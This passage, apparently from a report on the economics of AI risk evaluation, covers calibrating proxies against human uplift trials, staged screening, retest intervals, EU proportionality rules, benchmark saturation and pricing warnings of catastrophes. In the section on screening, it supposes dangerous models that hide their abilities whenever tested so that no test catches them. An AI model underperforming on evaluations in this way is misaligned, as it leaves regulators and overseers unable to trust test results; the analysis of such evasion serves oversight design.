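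Landesberg and Narayan use a weaker condition that an institute can check. The corrected judge's errors on each new system must average out to zero, though it can be wrong about individual answers. To check this, the institute collects a few costly labels on the new system and compares them with the corrected scores. In their study, the correction carried over to three other systems but failed for one that they had told to be unhelpful, which the judge rated far too highly.

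The check takes fewer expert ratings than a fresh study only if the institute is willing to miss smaller shifts. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the corrected judge's errors have a standard deviation of 12 points. About 32 ratings give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point shift in the average error. The same chance of detecting a 3-point shift takes about 126 ratings, more than the 41 needed for the original estimate.

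A human trial is also a proxy, because researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends checking how closely the practice task resembles the real one. Active Site's trial was easier than a real attack because participants used a well-equipped laboratory and did the steps separately, whereas an attacker would have to obtain materials and combine all the steps. But a determined attacker might use the models more effectively than the volunteers did, 40 per cent of whom never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

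### One trial, several proxies

An institute that pays for a human trial can use it to check several proxies at once. Before the trial, it can collect forecasts and run benchmarks on the same models. During the trial, it can give participants written tests, record how far they get, and have an AI judge grade their conversations with the models. It can then compare each proxy with what participants achieved. Each extra proxy adds only its own cost, and the trial may cost less than people expect. METR estimates that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. By its estimates, the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the 94 per cent figure, cost about $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

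But the comparisons all depend on the same trial. If bad luck or a poor design made its result too low, every proxy calibrated against it will also give results that are too low, and averaging the proxies will not correct the error. An institute that tries many proxies and keeps the one that best matches a single trial may also have chosen one that matched by chance.

For a proxy that gives one score per model, the number of human results, m, is the number of models or groups of models that have been through a trial. The two-phase formula is not much use here, because it assumes that the institute knows how to scale the proxy. If the institute has to estimate the scaling from its human results, the first term of the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + 1/(m − 3), provided the scores follow a bell curve and the proxy scores are plentiful. With 41 human results, this hardly matters. With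 five, the factor is 1.5, so using a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 makes the variance of the estimate over a third larger than ignoring the proxy would. With three or fewer, the formula gives no finite answer.

Medical statisticians deal with the same difficulty by comparing a surrogate with the true outcome across many trials. AI research doesn't have that many trials, and the models in the existing ones aren't a random sample, since researchers usually choose the strongest available. For now, an institute can use one trial to rule out a proxy that was badly wrong, but not to work out what a benchmark score of 80 means for the next model.

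Splitting a trial into parts can lead to more progress. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague, reported in November 2026 on a new reading of the Active Site records by researchers from SecureBio and RAND. One task began with a planning step done entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who reached this step, the original analysis counted 56 as getting it right, but the new reading found that only 29 used a workable plan. Twelve of the 60 completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), compared with 21 per cent (12 of 56) on the original count.

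The reanalysis matters because a cheap test can measure the planning step for any new model, while only a trial could have measured the hands-on success rate. If a newer model gave all 60 people a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them then succeeded, 25 would complete the task instead of 12. This is a rough guess, because the people with bad plans may also have been worse at laboratory work, and it covers only one task. But it uses the trial's result while allowing for improvements in AI models since then.

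### How long a calibration lasts

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle poorly written questions better. A correction based on the 2025 trial would therefore probably understate what AI can do for novices now. Four leading models came out during the trial, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. The participant in METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite its result three months later.

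A correction to a proxy becomes less accurate as new generations of models appear. Suppose a corrected proxy starts with a standard error of 2 points, and each new generation moves its average error up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The typical error is √(4 + 9), or 3.6 points, after one generation and 6.3 points after four. Running the proxy more often does not reduce this error. The error grows faster if the changes tend to go in one direction, as they would if models keep getting easier for novices to use.

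METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. Whether that is often enough depends on what an outdated correction costs. Let K be the cost of a trial, and suppose that the yearly loss from relying on an old one rises by g for each year since it took place. The gap between trials that minimises the total cost is

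√(2K/g)

With K at $1.9 million, the best gap between trials is six months if g is about $15 million and a year if g is about $4 million. The best gap grows with the square root of a trial's cost, so a trial that costs four times as much should take place half as often. METR expects later trials to be quicker to set up than the first, which took four people more than a year, and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run them well. Testing several models together would also help, because adding another model costs little once a trial has its participants.

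### Slow trials or doubtful proxies

Those who favour cheap tests point out that an institute can run them on every new model, including before release. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) argues that missing a danger in biology is far worse than raising a false alarm, so waiting for the certainty of a human trial can do harm that critics of cheap tests rarely consider. Those who favour trials reply that biology benchmarks can no longer rule out danger because models now beat experts on most of them, and that the results of the one large laboratory trial were very different from the benchmark results.

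Both arguments are sound, and the safeguards example shows how they can both hold. Suppose the regulator thinks a benchmark is equally likely to be as good as test A or useless. If it is as good as test A, it catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and flags 10 per cent of safe ones. If it is useless, it flags 80 per cent of all models. A positive result then raises the probability of danger to only 16.5 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent threshold, so the regulator ignores the benchmark and it has no value.

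Suppose a human study could settle which kind of benchmark it is. The benchmark has a 50 per cent chance of being good, in which case it is worth $4.6 million for each model tested. The study is therefore worth $2.3 million per model, even if its results cover no model still awaiting a decision. At Active Site's price of $1.9 million, the study pays for itself if its finding stays valid for one more release. A trial of superseded models can still be worth the money if it shows whether the regulator can trust the benchmark on the next model. It is worth much less if the relationship between the benchmark and real ability changes with every model, and no one has yet repeated a large laboratory trial to find out whether it does.

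What a regulator should do while it waits for a trial depends on how much it has to lose. The regulator in the example releases models without safeguards unless it has evidence of danger, so a slow trial leaves the public exposed. The regulator with ten times as much at stake requires safeguards until it has evidence that a model is safe, so a slow trial costs it $20 million for each harmless model it guards in the meantime. METR adds that its schedule suits only releases that a company can withdraw or restrict later. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't do either, even if a trial finds a danger six months later. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones can take months to develop.

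## Testing in stages, repeating tests and stopping

A budget holder rarely has to commit to every measurement at the start. She can make a cheap measurement first and use the result to decide whether a more expensive one is worth buying.

### A cheap screen before a costly study

Suppose the regulator in the safeguards example can run test A for $0.2 million per model. It can also commission B, a $3 million human uplift study that flags 95 per cent of dangerous models and 2 per cent of safe ones. The errors of A and B are independent given whether the model is dangerous. The table gives the average per model for four plans, in millions of dollars.

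| Plan | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on every model | 80% | 10% | 4.60 | 0.20 | 4.40 |
| B on every model | 95% | 2% | 7.24 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| Both on every model | 95% | 2% | 7.24 | 3.20 | 4.04 |
| B only after a positive A | 76% | 0.2% | 6.04 | 0.71 | 5.33 |

If the regulator always runs test B, the result of test A never changes its decision. When A is negative and B is positive, the probability of danger is 54 per cent. When A is positive and B is negative, it is 4 per cent. The regulator's threshold is 20 per cent, so it follows B in both cases and does not need to pay for A.

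Test A is worth running because it shows when test B is worth buying. B is worth $8.49 million to the regulator after a positive A, but only $1.44 million after a negative one, which is less than B's price. Nearly all of the $8.49 million comes from clearing false alarms. Out of 100 models, A flags nine safe ones, and B clears almost all of them. The staged plan catches fewer dangerous models than A alone, because B wrongly clears a few that A caught and is never run on the ones A missed.

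The best screen may therefore be a test that looks poor by itself. Used alone, the wide-net test from earlier is worth less than half as much as A because it flags so many safe models, but B can clear its false alarms. If the wide-net test also costs $0.2 million, using it as the screen gives a net value of $5.82 million, compared with $5.33 million for A.

A regulator with ten times as much to lose should instead run B only on models that A has cleared. It requires safeguards unless it has good evidence of safety, and after a positive result on A, even a negative result on B would not reassure it enough to waive them. Running B only on cleared models gives a net value of $12.2 million, compared with $9.7 million for running B on every model.

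### What the screen hides

Screening with A lets through 20 per cent of dangerous models. If only flagged models go on to B, the regulator will never see the ones A misses, however bad A becomes. This matters because, if A caught fewer than about 65 per cent of dangerous models, the regulator would do better to drop it and run B on every model.

The usual check on A is to run B on a random sample of the models that A cleared. Following up one in ten costs about $0.13 million per model tested, after subtracting the value of finding dangerous models. This is cheap, but it measures A's sensitivity slowly. B should flag 4.2 per cent of the models A clears if A is working as expected, and 8.4 per cent if A's sensitivity has fallen to 40 per cent. The regulator would need roughly 180 follow-ups, costing more than $500 million, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall with a 5 per cent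 risk of a false alarm.

There may never be that many models to follow up. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules for the most advanced models say they assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. An institute could learn more by sampling a model's individual answers. A single benchmark run can produce thousands of answers that the software marks as failures, and experts can reread a random few hundred for much less than a human study costs.

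Random follow-up can also deter cheating. In Srivastava's example, a developer cheats only if the chance of detection is below 34 per cent. If the regulator followed up about 36 per cent of cleared models, a developer that had trained a dangerous model to pass A would face a 34 per cent chance of detection.

All of this assumes that B can detect what A missed. Suppose half of all dangerous models hide their abilities whenever anyone tests them, so that A and B both miss them. B would then flag only 3.0 per cent of the models A had cleared, compared with the expected 4.2 per cent. The screen would seem to be working better than planned while more than 60 per cent of dangerous models got through. More follow-ups with B would not reveal the problem. The regulator would need other evidence, such as an inspection of how the developer trained the model or a record of its behaviour in use.

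### Proportionality in European law

European law already requires regulators to weigh the benefit of a test against its burden. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain how this could work for AI. Several of them, including both lead authors, work at the EU's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must pass three tests:

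- *Suitability*: it must be effective enough to serve its purpose. For an AI evaluation, this means being realistic, able to detect changes in performance, tied to a specific risk, and scientifically rigorous.
- *Necessity*: no other measure that is at least as effective may impose a lower burden. Burden includes money, computing and staff time, as well as intrusion into the company's business.
- *Balancing*: the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

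Mougan and colleagues treat each evaluation as a point on a graph of burden against effectiveness. The necessary evaluations lie on the frontier, where any cut in burden would reduce effectiveness, and balancing means choosing a point along that frontier.

Mougan and colleagues use the example of a criminal using a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. In HonestCyberEval, the tester shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. This test is cheap, and a model that fails it even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but passing is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the work of human security experts and covers more stages of an attack, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym uses a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. Mougan and colleagues conclude that some versions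 of each method are on the frontier. They suggest that a regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require one of the others only if there are signs of higher risk. Their comparison is qualitative and gives no costs, so a regulator could not yet draw the frontier from their article.

They also admit that measuring an evaluation's informational value, and weighing it against the burden, is an open challenge. They doubt that any single measure will be enough, because one evaluation may be more informative about one aspect of a risk and less informative about another. The EVSI is a single measure that allows such comparisons, but it only partly solves the problem because it needs losses and error rates that regulators seldom have.

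The three tests are easy to apply in the safeguards example because all the numbers are given. Running both A and B on every model fails the necessity test, because B alone is just as effective and costs less. The other three plans are on the frontier. Running B on every model would probably pass the balancing test too, since it costs $3 million and is worth $7.24 million. But it costs $2.29 million more than the staged plan and adds only $1.20 million of value. A plan can therefore pass the legal test, which rules out only clearly excessive measures, without being the best choice.

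The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes staged testing. Companies can follow the code to meet their legal duties.

| Question | What companies commit to |
|---|---|
| When to run cheap tests | Lighter evaluations at set trigger points, such as a date, an amount of training or a change in who can use the model |
| When to go further | Broader or deeper assessment if light tests, monitoring after release or serious incidents call for it; a full assessment before release in any case |
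| What not to repeat | Earlier assessments that are still appropriate |
| How often to report | An update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe |
| Who can skip outside evaluators | A model similar to one already judged safe, if it scores no higher on light benchmarks and there is no other reason to expect more risk |

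The approach in the last row uses cheap benchmarks as a screen, so it can overlook whatever they miss. It is weakest when the benchmarks have become too easy. If the older model already scored close to the maximum, a much more capable one can't score noticeably higher. To guard against this, the code requires up-to-date benchmarks and makes companies consider other differences between the models.

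The European Commission can also run evaluations itself. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure.

### How often to test again

A model's risk can change after release, for example when its developer gives it new tools. How often to repeat a test depends on how fast such changes come and how much it costs to notice one late. Suppose a test costs d, changes occur λ times a year on average, and each year of delay in noticing one costs c. If the regulator tests every T years, it spends d/T a year on testing. A change falls on average halfway between two tests, so delay costs λcT/2 a year. The total is lowest when

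T = √(2d/(λc))

This is the square-root rule for renewing a calibration trial, with λc in place of g. If dangerous changes come once every two years on average and each month of delay costs $10 million, the regulator should repeat test A about every 30 days and study B about every four months. If delay cost four times as much, or changes came four times as often, the regulator should halve both intervals.

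The formula assumes that changes are rare compared with tests and that the test is never wrong. Bayraktar, Ekström and Guo (2020), in *Disorder Detection with Costly Observations*, solve a harder version in which each reading is noisy, so the observer must decide when to look and when to conclude that something has changed. In *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022), an observer watches a free signal continuously and pays for inspections. These can miss the fault, so it may take several to find it, as when a doctor tests for early cancer. An AI institute could use public scores and incident reports as the free signal to decide when to run its own tests.

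Missed detections shorten the best interval between tests. If each test has a 20 per cent chance of missing a change, the average delay in detecting it rises from half an interval to three quarters, and the best interval for test A falls from 30 days to about 24. This holds only if each repeat has an independent chance of detecting the change. If a test misses a model's ability because its questions don't cover that ability, every repeat will miss it too.

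Studies of other kinds of inspection also find that costs affect timing. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) finds that the best interval between samples in a factory lengthens as sampling gets more expensive. If the interval has to be very long, it is best not to start the process, because a fault could go unnoticed for too long. *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) finds that raising the penalty for a manufacturing failure can make the best inspection date earlier, and that the date is more sensitive to penalties at plants more prone to disruption.

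Testing at fixed intervals is usually not the best schedule. *Should managed populations be monitored every year?* (2006) examined the counts of red kangaroos that managers in South Australia use to set hunting quotas. A schedule that depended on the last count, its uncertainty and recent rainfall could do better than counting at fixed intervals. A new count mattered most when the predicted population was very uncertain or close to a critical threshold, and least when no result would have changed the quota. For AI, the schedule would depend on large increases in training or new sets of tools instead of rainfall. A model that scored just below a safeguards threshold should be tested again sooner than one that scored far below it.

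### When acting beats learning more

The simplest rule is to stop testing when no affordable test could change the decision. After positive results on tests A and B, the probability of danger is 98 per cent. A negative result on a second run of B would lower that to 68 per cent, which is still high enough to require safeguards, so the regulator should require them and spend the $3 million elsewhere. As with repeats of test A, the analyst should check combinations of further tests as well as single ones.

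Conservationists have argued about this for longer than AI institutes have. McDonald-Madden, Baxter and colleagues (2010), in *Monitoring does not always count*, report that monitoring often takes 10 per cent or more of conservation agencies' budgets. They offer a decision tree for judging whether it will improve management. The manager asks whether she knows the threats and the possible responses, whether the right response depends on the current state of the population, whether she is unsure which response works best, and whether she has the time and money to find out. They apply it to three species:

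- Killer whales off western Canada had declined for reasons that nobody understood. Counting them again would only confirm the decline, so the money should go first to finding the cause.
- Florida scrub jays need shrubs between one and two metres high, and managers burn the vegetation when it grows taller. Measuring the shrubs is worthwhile because the height decides the action.
- Tasmanian devils were dying of a contagious facial tumour, and nobody knew which response would work. With five years of funding, managers could try responses and measure the results. If they had lacked money and a cost-effective way to monitor, they should have picked the most promising response and gone ahead.

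An institute that has watched hacking scores rise for three years may gain little from measuring them for a fourth if it still doesn't know which defences work. Testing the defences would be a better use of the money.

Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle (2013), in *Counting the books while the library burns*, note many cases of species that went extinct, locally or everywhere, while scientists were monitoring them. They want every monitoring programme to have a plan for action. The EU's code similarly requires companies to describe in advance which safeguards they would need at each level of risk.

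A regulator can sometimes act now and keep learning. Suppose test A flags a model already in use, and study B takes six months. The regulator can require safeguards at once and lift them if B clears the model. If the model will stay in use for two years, and both the harm and the cost of safeguards are spread evenly over that time, B is still worth three quarters of $8.49 million, or $6.37 million. If the model will be replaced after nine months, B is worth only $2.83 million, less than it costs. The regulator should then keep the safeguards and skip the study, unless the result would also help with later models.

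### Retiring a saturated test

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score so near its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but benchmarks put together by experts lasted longer.

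They measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. They calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. A 400-question benchmark therefore counts as if it had 20 questions. If its best score is 92 per cent and its fifth best is 90 per cent, the index is 0.95, or "very high" saturation. With all 400 questions counted, it would be 0.38, or "moderate".

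This choice matters for anyone using the index to decide which benchmarks to retire. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per cent of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index is good for deciding which benchmarks to review first, but a score above 0.9 isn't enough reason to drop one.

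The index can also be high when every leading model does badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation* and note that such a benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model appears. For monitoring, a hacking test that every model fails may be one of the best to keep, because the first pass would warn that models have become better at hacking.

If screen A is saturated, meaning it flags every new model, every model goes on to B and the institute pays for both tests, at $3.20 million per model. Dropping A would then save $0.2 million per model. A might still be useful for smaller models if it doesn't flag them all, so the institute could retire it for the leading models only.

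### What stopping destroys

Mongabay's *Conservation collects more data than ever* (2026) warns that some monitoring programmes with no defined purpose continue because they always have. But stopping a programme ends the record that later measurements would be compared with.

*Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns* (Wintle, Runge and Bekessy, 2010) gives examples of what such records can do. Tasmanian wildlife officers had surveyed mammals by spotlight along roads since 1975, for general purposes unrelated to disease. When a facial tumour disease appeared in Tasmanian devils, researchers used those surveys to link it to the fall in devil numbers. They could respond without waiting for a new study, for which uninfected comparison populations would have been hard to find. Property owners first noticed white-nose syndrome in American bats, and routine counts then helped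 to show how fast it was killing them.

These examples were chosen because they succeeded, and surveys that never prove useful are rarely written up. *Experimenting with the past to improve environmental monitoring programs* cites several studies finding that long-term monitoring contributes disproportionately to science and policy, but the programmes that survive long enough to be studied are probably better than average. McDonald-Madden and colleagues concede that long-term monitoring often has unforeseen benefits, but they know of no rigorous way to evaluate it in advance. They suspect that most such programmes end for reasons unrelated to cost and benefit, such as the departure of the person who started them.

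Wintle and colleagues conclude that broad monitoring for surprises is defensible if it is more likely than targeted monitoring to reveal something unforeseen and the discovery would be worth much more than what targeted monitoring would achieve. Suppose an institute could spend $1 million on another targeted test worth $2 million, or reserve it for open-ended testing. If open-ended testing raises the chance of spotting an unforeseen danger from 1 to 3 per cent, early discovery must be worth more than $100 million for open-ended testing to be the better choice. But nobody can calculate the 3 per cent, because it depends on a test's power to detect something that nobody has thought of. The EU's code requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour but doesn't set an amount.

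When an institute has to cut measurements, it should start with those it could recreate later. If it keeps a benchmark's questions and software, and the old models remain available, it can rerun the benchmark in five years and fill the gap. It can't later collect a panel's expectations from 2026, or find volunteers who have never used AI. If the old models may be withdrawn, it should run a benchmark and its replacement side by side on several models before dropping the old benchmark, so that it can join the two series.

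## Pricing warning of unprecedented events

Like open-ended testing, some targeted indicators are hard to price. The institute knows exactly which event it fears, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic, but that event has never happened. The EVSI formula still applies, but it requires a base rate, a hit rate and a loss, and there are no past cases from which to estimate them.

Analysts usually estimate base rates by counting past events, but a count of zero is consistent with many rates. Suppose regulators have watched 100 releases of advanced models without a catastrophe. The simplest estimate of the chance of a catastrophe per release is zero. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary safe release to the record, gives 1 in 102, or 0.98 per cent. A rule due to Harold Jeffreys adds half of each and gives 0.50 per cent. All three estimates are standard,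 and the record isn't enough to tell which is closest to the true rate.

The hit rate, or sensitivity, is unknown because nobody has real cases to test the indicator on. The average loss is also unknown, since a pandemic might kill thousands of people or billions. That average depends heavily on the worst cases, for which nobody has a reliable upper limit.

### A tenfold disagreement

Suppose the model in the safeguards example could cause a loss of $10 billion instead of $100 million. Safeguards still cost $20 million, and test A still catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and flags 10 per cent of safe ones. The action threshold falls to 20/10,000, or 0.2 per cent.

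| Prior | Best action without a test | Danger after a positive | Danger after a negative | Value of test A ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Release | 0.08% | 0.002% | 0 |
| 0.1% | Release | 0.79% | 0.022% | 6.0 |
| 1% | Require safeguards | 7.5% | 0.22% | 0 |

With the lowest prior, the regulator releases the model even after a positive result, because the danger is still below the threshold. With the highest, the regulator requires safeguards even after a negative result, because the danger is still just above the threshold. Test A has value only for priors between 0.025 and 0.89 per cent. Two officials whose priors differ tenfold can therefore disagree about whether the test has any value, and the one who thinks it has none may be either the more worried or the less worried of the two. Real disagreements can be larger. The experts and superforecasters in the 2024 conditional-trees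 study differed almost seventyfold on the risk of extinction.

The record of 100 quiet releases doesn't settle how much Test A is worth either. The test is worth nothing at a prior of zero, $8.0 million at Jeffreys' 0.50 per cent, and nothing at Laplace's 0.98 per cent.

### Break-even analysis

An analyst who can't estimate an input can calculate which values would make the indicator worth its cost. If test A costs $1 million, it is worth its cost when the prior probability is between 0.038 and 0.84 per cent, or roughly between 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 120. An official who can't name a probability may still be able to say whether it lies in that range.

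The analyst can do the same for the other missing inputs. With a prior of 0.1 per cent, the test pays for itself if the loss is between $3.8 billion and $85 billion. With that prior and a loss of $10 billion, it pays for itself if it catches at least 30 per cent of dangerous models. This is encouraging because the test could be much worse than its designers believe and still be worth buying.

Break-even figures for warning systems often give only the minimum probability of the event at which the system is worth its cost. That is a mistake when the decision maker could take precautions even with no warning, because above some higher probability she should take them without waiting for one.

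The method's main weakness is that it varies one input while holding the others fixed. If test A catches only 50 per cent of dangerous models, for example, the range of priors at which it is worth running shrinks to between 0.060 and 0.34 per cent. If the range covers only some of the priors that informed people hold, they will still disagree about whether to run the test.

### Using several priors

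A regulator could instead average the priors. If it gives equal weight to 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent, its prior is 0.37 per cent, and test A is worth $10.5 million to it, more than at any of the three priors separately. The test is worth most at the threshold of 0.2 per cent, and its value falls about four times more slowly above that point than below it. But the highest prior accounts for nine tenths of the average. One more adviser who puts the danger at 10 per cent would raise the average to 2.8 per cent and make the test worthless.

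Other rules need no weights. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed one of them, *minimax regret*, in 1951. The regret of a policy is how much worse it does, at a given prior, than the best policy for that prior. The regulator finds each policy's largest regret and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The table gives regrets in millions of dollars, including the $1 million price of the test.

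| Policy | Prior 0.01% | Prior 0.1% | Prior 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 0 | 5.0 | 80 | 80 |
| Require safeguards on every model | 19 | 15 | 0 | 19 |
| Run test A and follow it | 2.2 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Using test A is the best policy under only one of the three priors, but it is close to the best under the other two, so the rule selects it. A more pessimistic rule, which selects the policy with the smallest expected loss under its worst prior, would select safeguards on every model and no test.

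Minimax regret is very sensitive to which priors the regulator includes. If the highest prior is above about 1.8 per cent, the rule switches to safeguards on every model. With this rule, the regulator has to decide which priors are reasonable enough to consider, rather than which one is right. That may be easier, but the most extreme adviser still has the most influence.

### Precursors and near misses

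A catastrophe that has never happened may still have had precursors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used precursors since 1979, reviewing faults at power stations and estimating how likely each one was to lead to reactor core damage, given the safety systems that were still working.

For AI, the precursor might be a model that guides a novice through one difficult stage of making a pathogen. Suppose testers find this in 2 per cent of new models, and experts think that one such model in 20 would lead to a catastrophe if released without safeguards. The chance of catastrophe from releasing a new model without safeguards is then 0.1 per cent. Testers can measure the 2 per cent within a few years and check whether an indicator detects the precursor, but the one in 20 is still a judgement. That second figure is easier to estimate for reactors, because engineers know which pumps and valves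 would have to fail next.

A funder can also price the indicator on lesser harms alone. Test A is worth $4.6 million in the original safeguards example. If the same test also warns of a catastrophe, the funder can buy it for the lesser danger and treat the catastrophe warning as a bonus. This approach risks favouring indicators of common harms, which may not detect the events that lead to a rare one. People can also mistake a lucky near miss for proof that their defences work.

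### A fixed share of the budget

When none of these calculations gives a clear answer, an institute can reserve part of its budget for rare events and let experts decide how to spend it. This keeps indicators of such events from always losing funding to tests whose benefits are easier to count. But the size of the reserve is arbitrary, and the people who spend it face little pressure to justify it.

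A break-even calculation can show how effective the spending must be to justify its share of the budget. A tenth of AISI's budget is £6.6 million a year. If the catastrophe would cost £10 billion and a warning would avert half of that, the spending is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of averting that loss by at least 0.13 percentage points a year. An institute that finds this figure implausibly high or low should change the share.

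### The dismal theorem

One well-known argument holds that cost-benefit analysis can break down altogether when the possible loss has no limit. It comes from the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. His "dismal theorem" rests on three premises:

1. The poorer people become, the more each extra unit of consumption is worth to them, without limit. If consumption falls to a fraction C of today's level, an extra unit is worth C^−η times as much as it is today, where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, it is worth 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth of today's consumption.
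2. Consumption could fall to any fraction of today's level, however small.
3. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. People have to estimate the spread from n observations, starting with a prior that makes very wide spreads unlikely but doesn't exclude them. A number k describes how strongly the prior counts against wide spreads.

Weitzman derives from the third premise that the distribution of outcomes is *fat-tailed*, meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. It falls only as a power of the size of the drop measured on a logarithmic scale, roughly |ln C|^−(n + k), even if outcomes would follow a bell curve once the spread was known.

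If n + k is 10, a drop to one 485-millionth of today's consumption is about a thousand times less likely than a drop to one 22,000th. But under the first premise, an extra unit of consumption is worth 485 million times as much after the larger drop. The product of probability and worth therefore keeps growing as the outcomes get worse, and the average worth over all outcomes is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes the average finite.

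Weitzman doesn't think society should pay an infinite price. He removes the infinity by assuming a level of consumption below which people die, and he ties that level to λ, a measure of how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. For one person's life, he puts λ at about 100 times annual consumption. For civilisation, it would presumably be much higher, but nobody knows how to measure it. With η = 2, his model implies that society would give up a share 1 − 1/(1 + qλ) of its consumption to remove a probability q of its own end. That share depends mainly on λ. If q is 0.5 per cent, the share is 33 per cent when λ is 100, 83 per cent when it is 1,000 and 98 per cent when it is 10,000.

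### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus of Yale, whose climate models were among those Weitzman was criticising, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem. But *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) concludes that the theorem's conditions are limited and don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), sets out several objections.

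He finds the first premise unrealistic. If deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion, a society that obeyed the premise would pay it however small the chance of impact. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

The second premise fails if scientists can establish an upper limit. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Nobody has a comparable record for estimating the most damage that AI could do.

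Fat tails are not sufficient either, because the probability has to fall slowly enough relative to how fast the harm grows. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated how quickly larger falls become rarer. Using an exponent of 3 for that rate, he concluded that the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. By the usual definition of the exponent, a risk aversion of 3 would be enough, and he estimated the exponent for the very worst falls at only 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75. His conclusion still holds at Weitzman's risk aversion of 2, but only narrowly. These were also national disasters, in which other countries could still send aid and buy exports.

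His most useful objection for anyone buying indicators is that the theorem doesn't include policies, so it shows that the expected harm is infinite but not that any action would reduce it. If no action could prevent the worst outcomes, they should not affect which action to choose.

Weitzman (2009) replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that he cared more about the basic ideas than their mathematical form. He added that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the same family of utility functions, so its results also depend on how people value extreme outcomes. This seems right, and Nordhaus himself advises careful attention to extreme events, among which he lists asteroids and "robotic enslavement". Weitzman had listed "runaway computer systems" as a possible catastrophe, though he considered climate change the most worrying on his list.

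### What an unlimited loss means for warning

In the safeguards example, the dismal theorem is a reason not to spend on early warning, although it may seem to justify unlimited spending. With a prior of 0.1 per cent, test A is worth most, $14.0 million, when the possible loss is $20 billion. Its value falls as the loss grows beyond that, reaching zero at about $90 billion. If the loss were infinite, the regulator would require safeguards on every model whatever the test showed.

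A warning regains its value if precautions are too scarce or dangerous to take everywhere, or if safeguards can avert only part of the loss. Suppose safeguards can avert at most $10 billion, however large the catastrophe. Test A is then worth $6.0 million at a prior of 0.1 per cent, whether the worst case would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. The analyst therefore doesn't need to limit the possible loss if she can limit the amount the response would save.

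Nordhaus also suggests checking whether adding rarer events changes the decision. An engineer writing a building code might first plan for earthquakes that occur once a century, then add those that occur once in 1,000 years and once in 10,000. If the best distance from the fault stops changing, the rarest earthquakes don't matter for the code. An AI institute could likewise add rarer and worse scenarios to its calculations until its choice of indicators stops changing. If the choice keeps changing, the institute will know that the choice rests on judgement.

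### Asteroids

Engineers and economists have priced warnings of several rare disasters, and asteroids are the case with the best data. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) asked whether to look for objects less than a kilometre across. An expert team filled in each of the inputs that AI institutes lack:

- For the base rate, it estimated how many objects of each size cross the Earth's neighbourhood. Objects of at least 50 to 100 metres strike about once in 1,000 years, and those larger than a kilometre about once in 500,000.
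- For the hit rate, it simulated each telescope's search, allowing for clouds, moonlight and the seasons.
- For the loss, it valued each casualty at $1.6 million, give or take $1.1 million. This was an American figure scaled down to average world income. It added $98,000 per person affected for damage to infrastructure.

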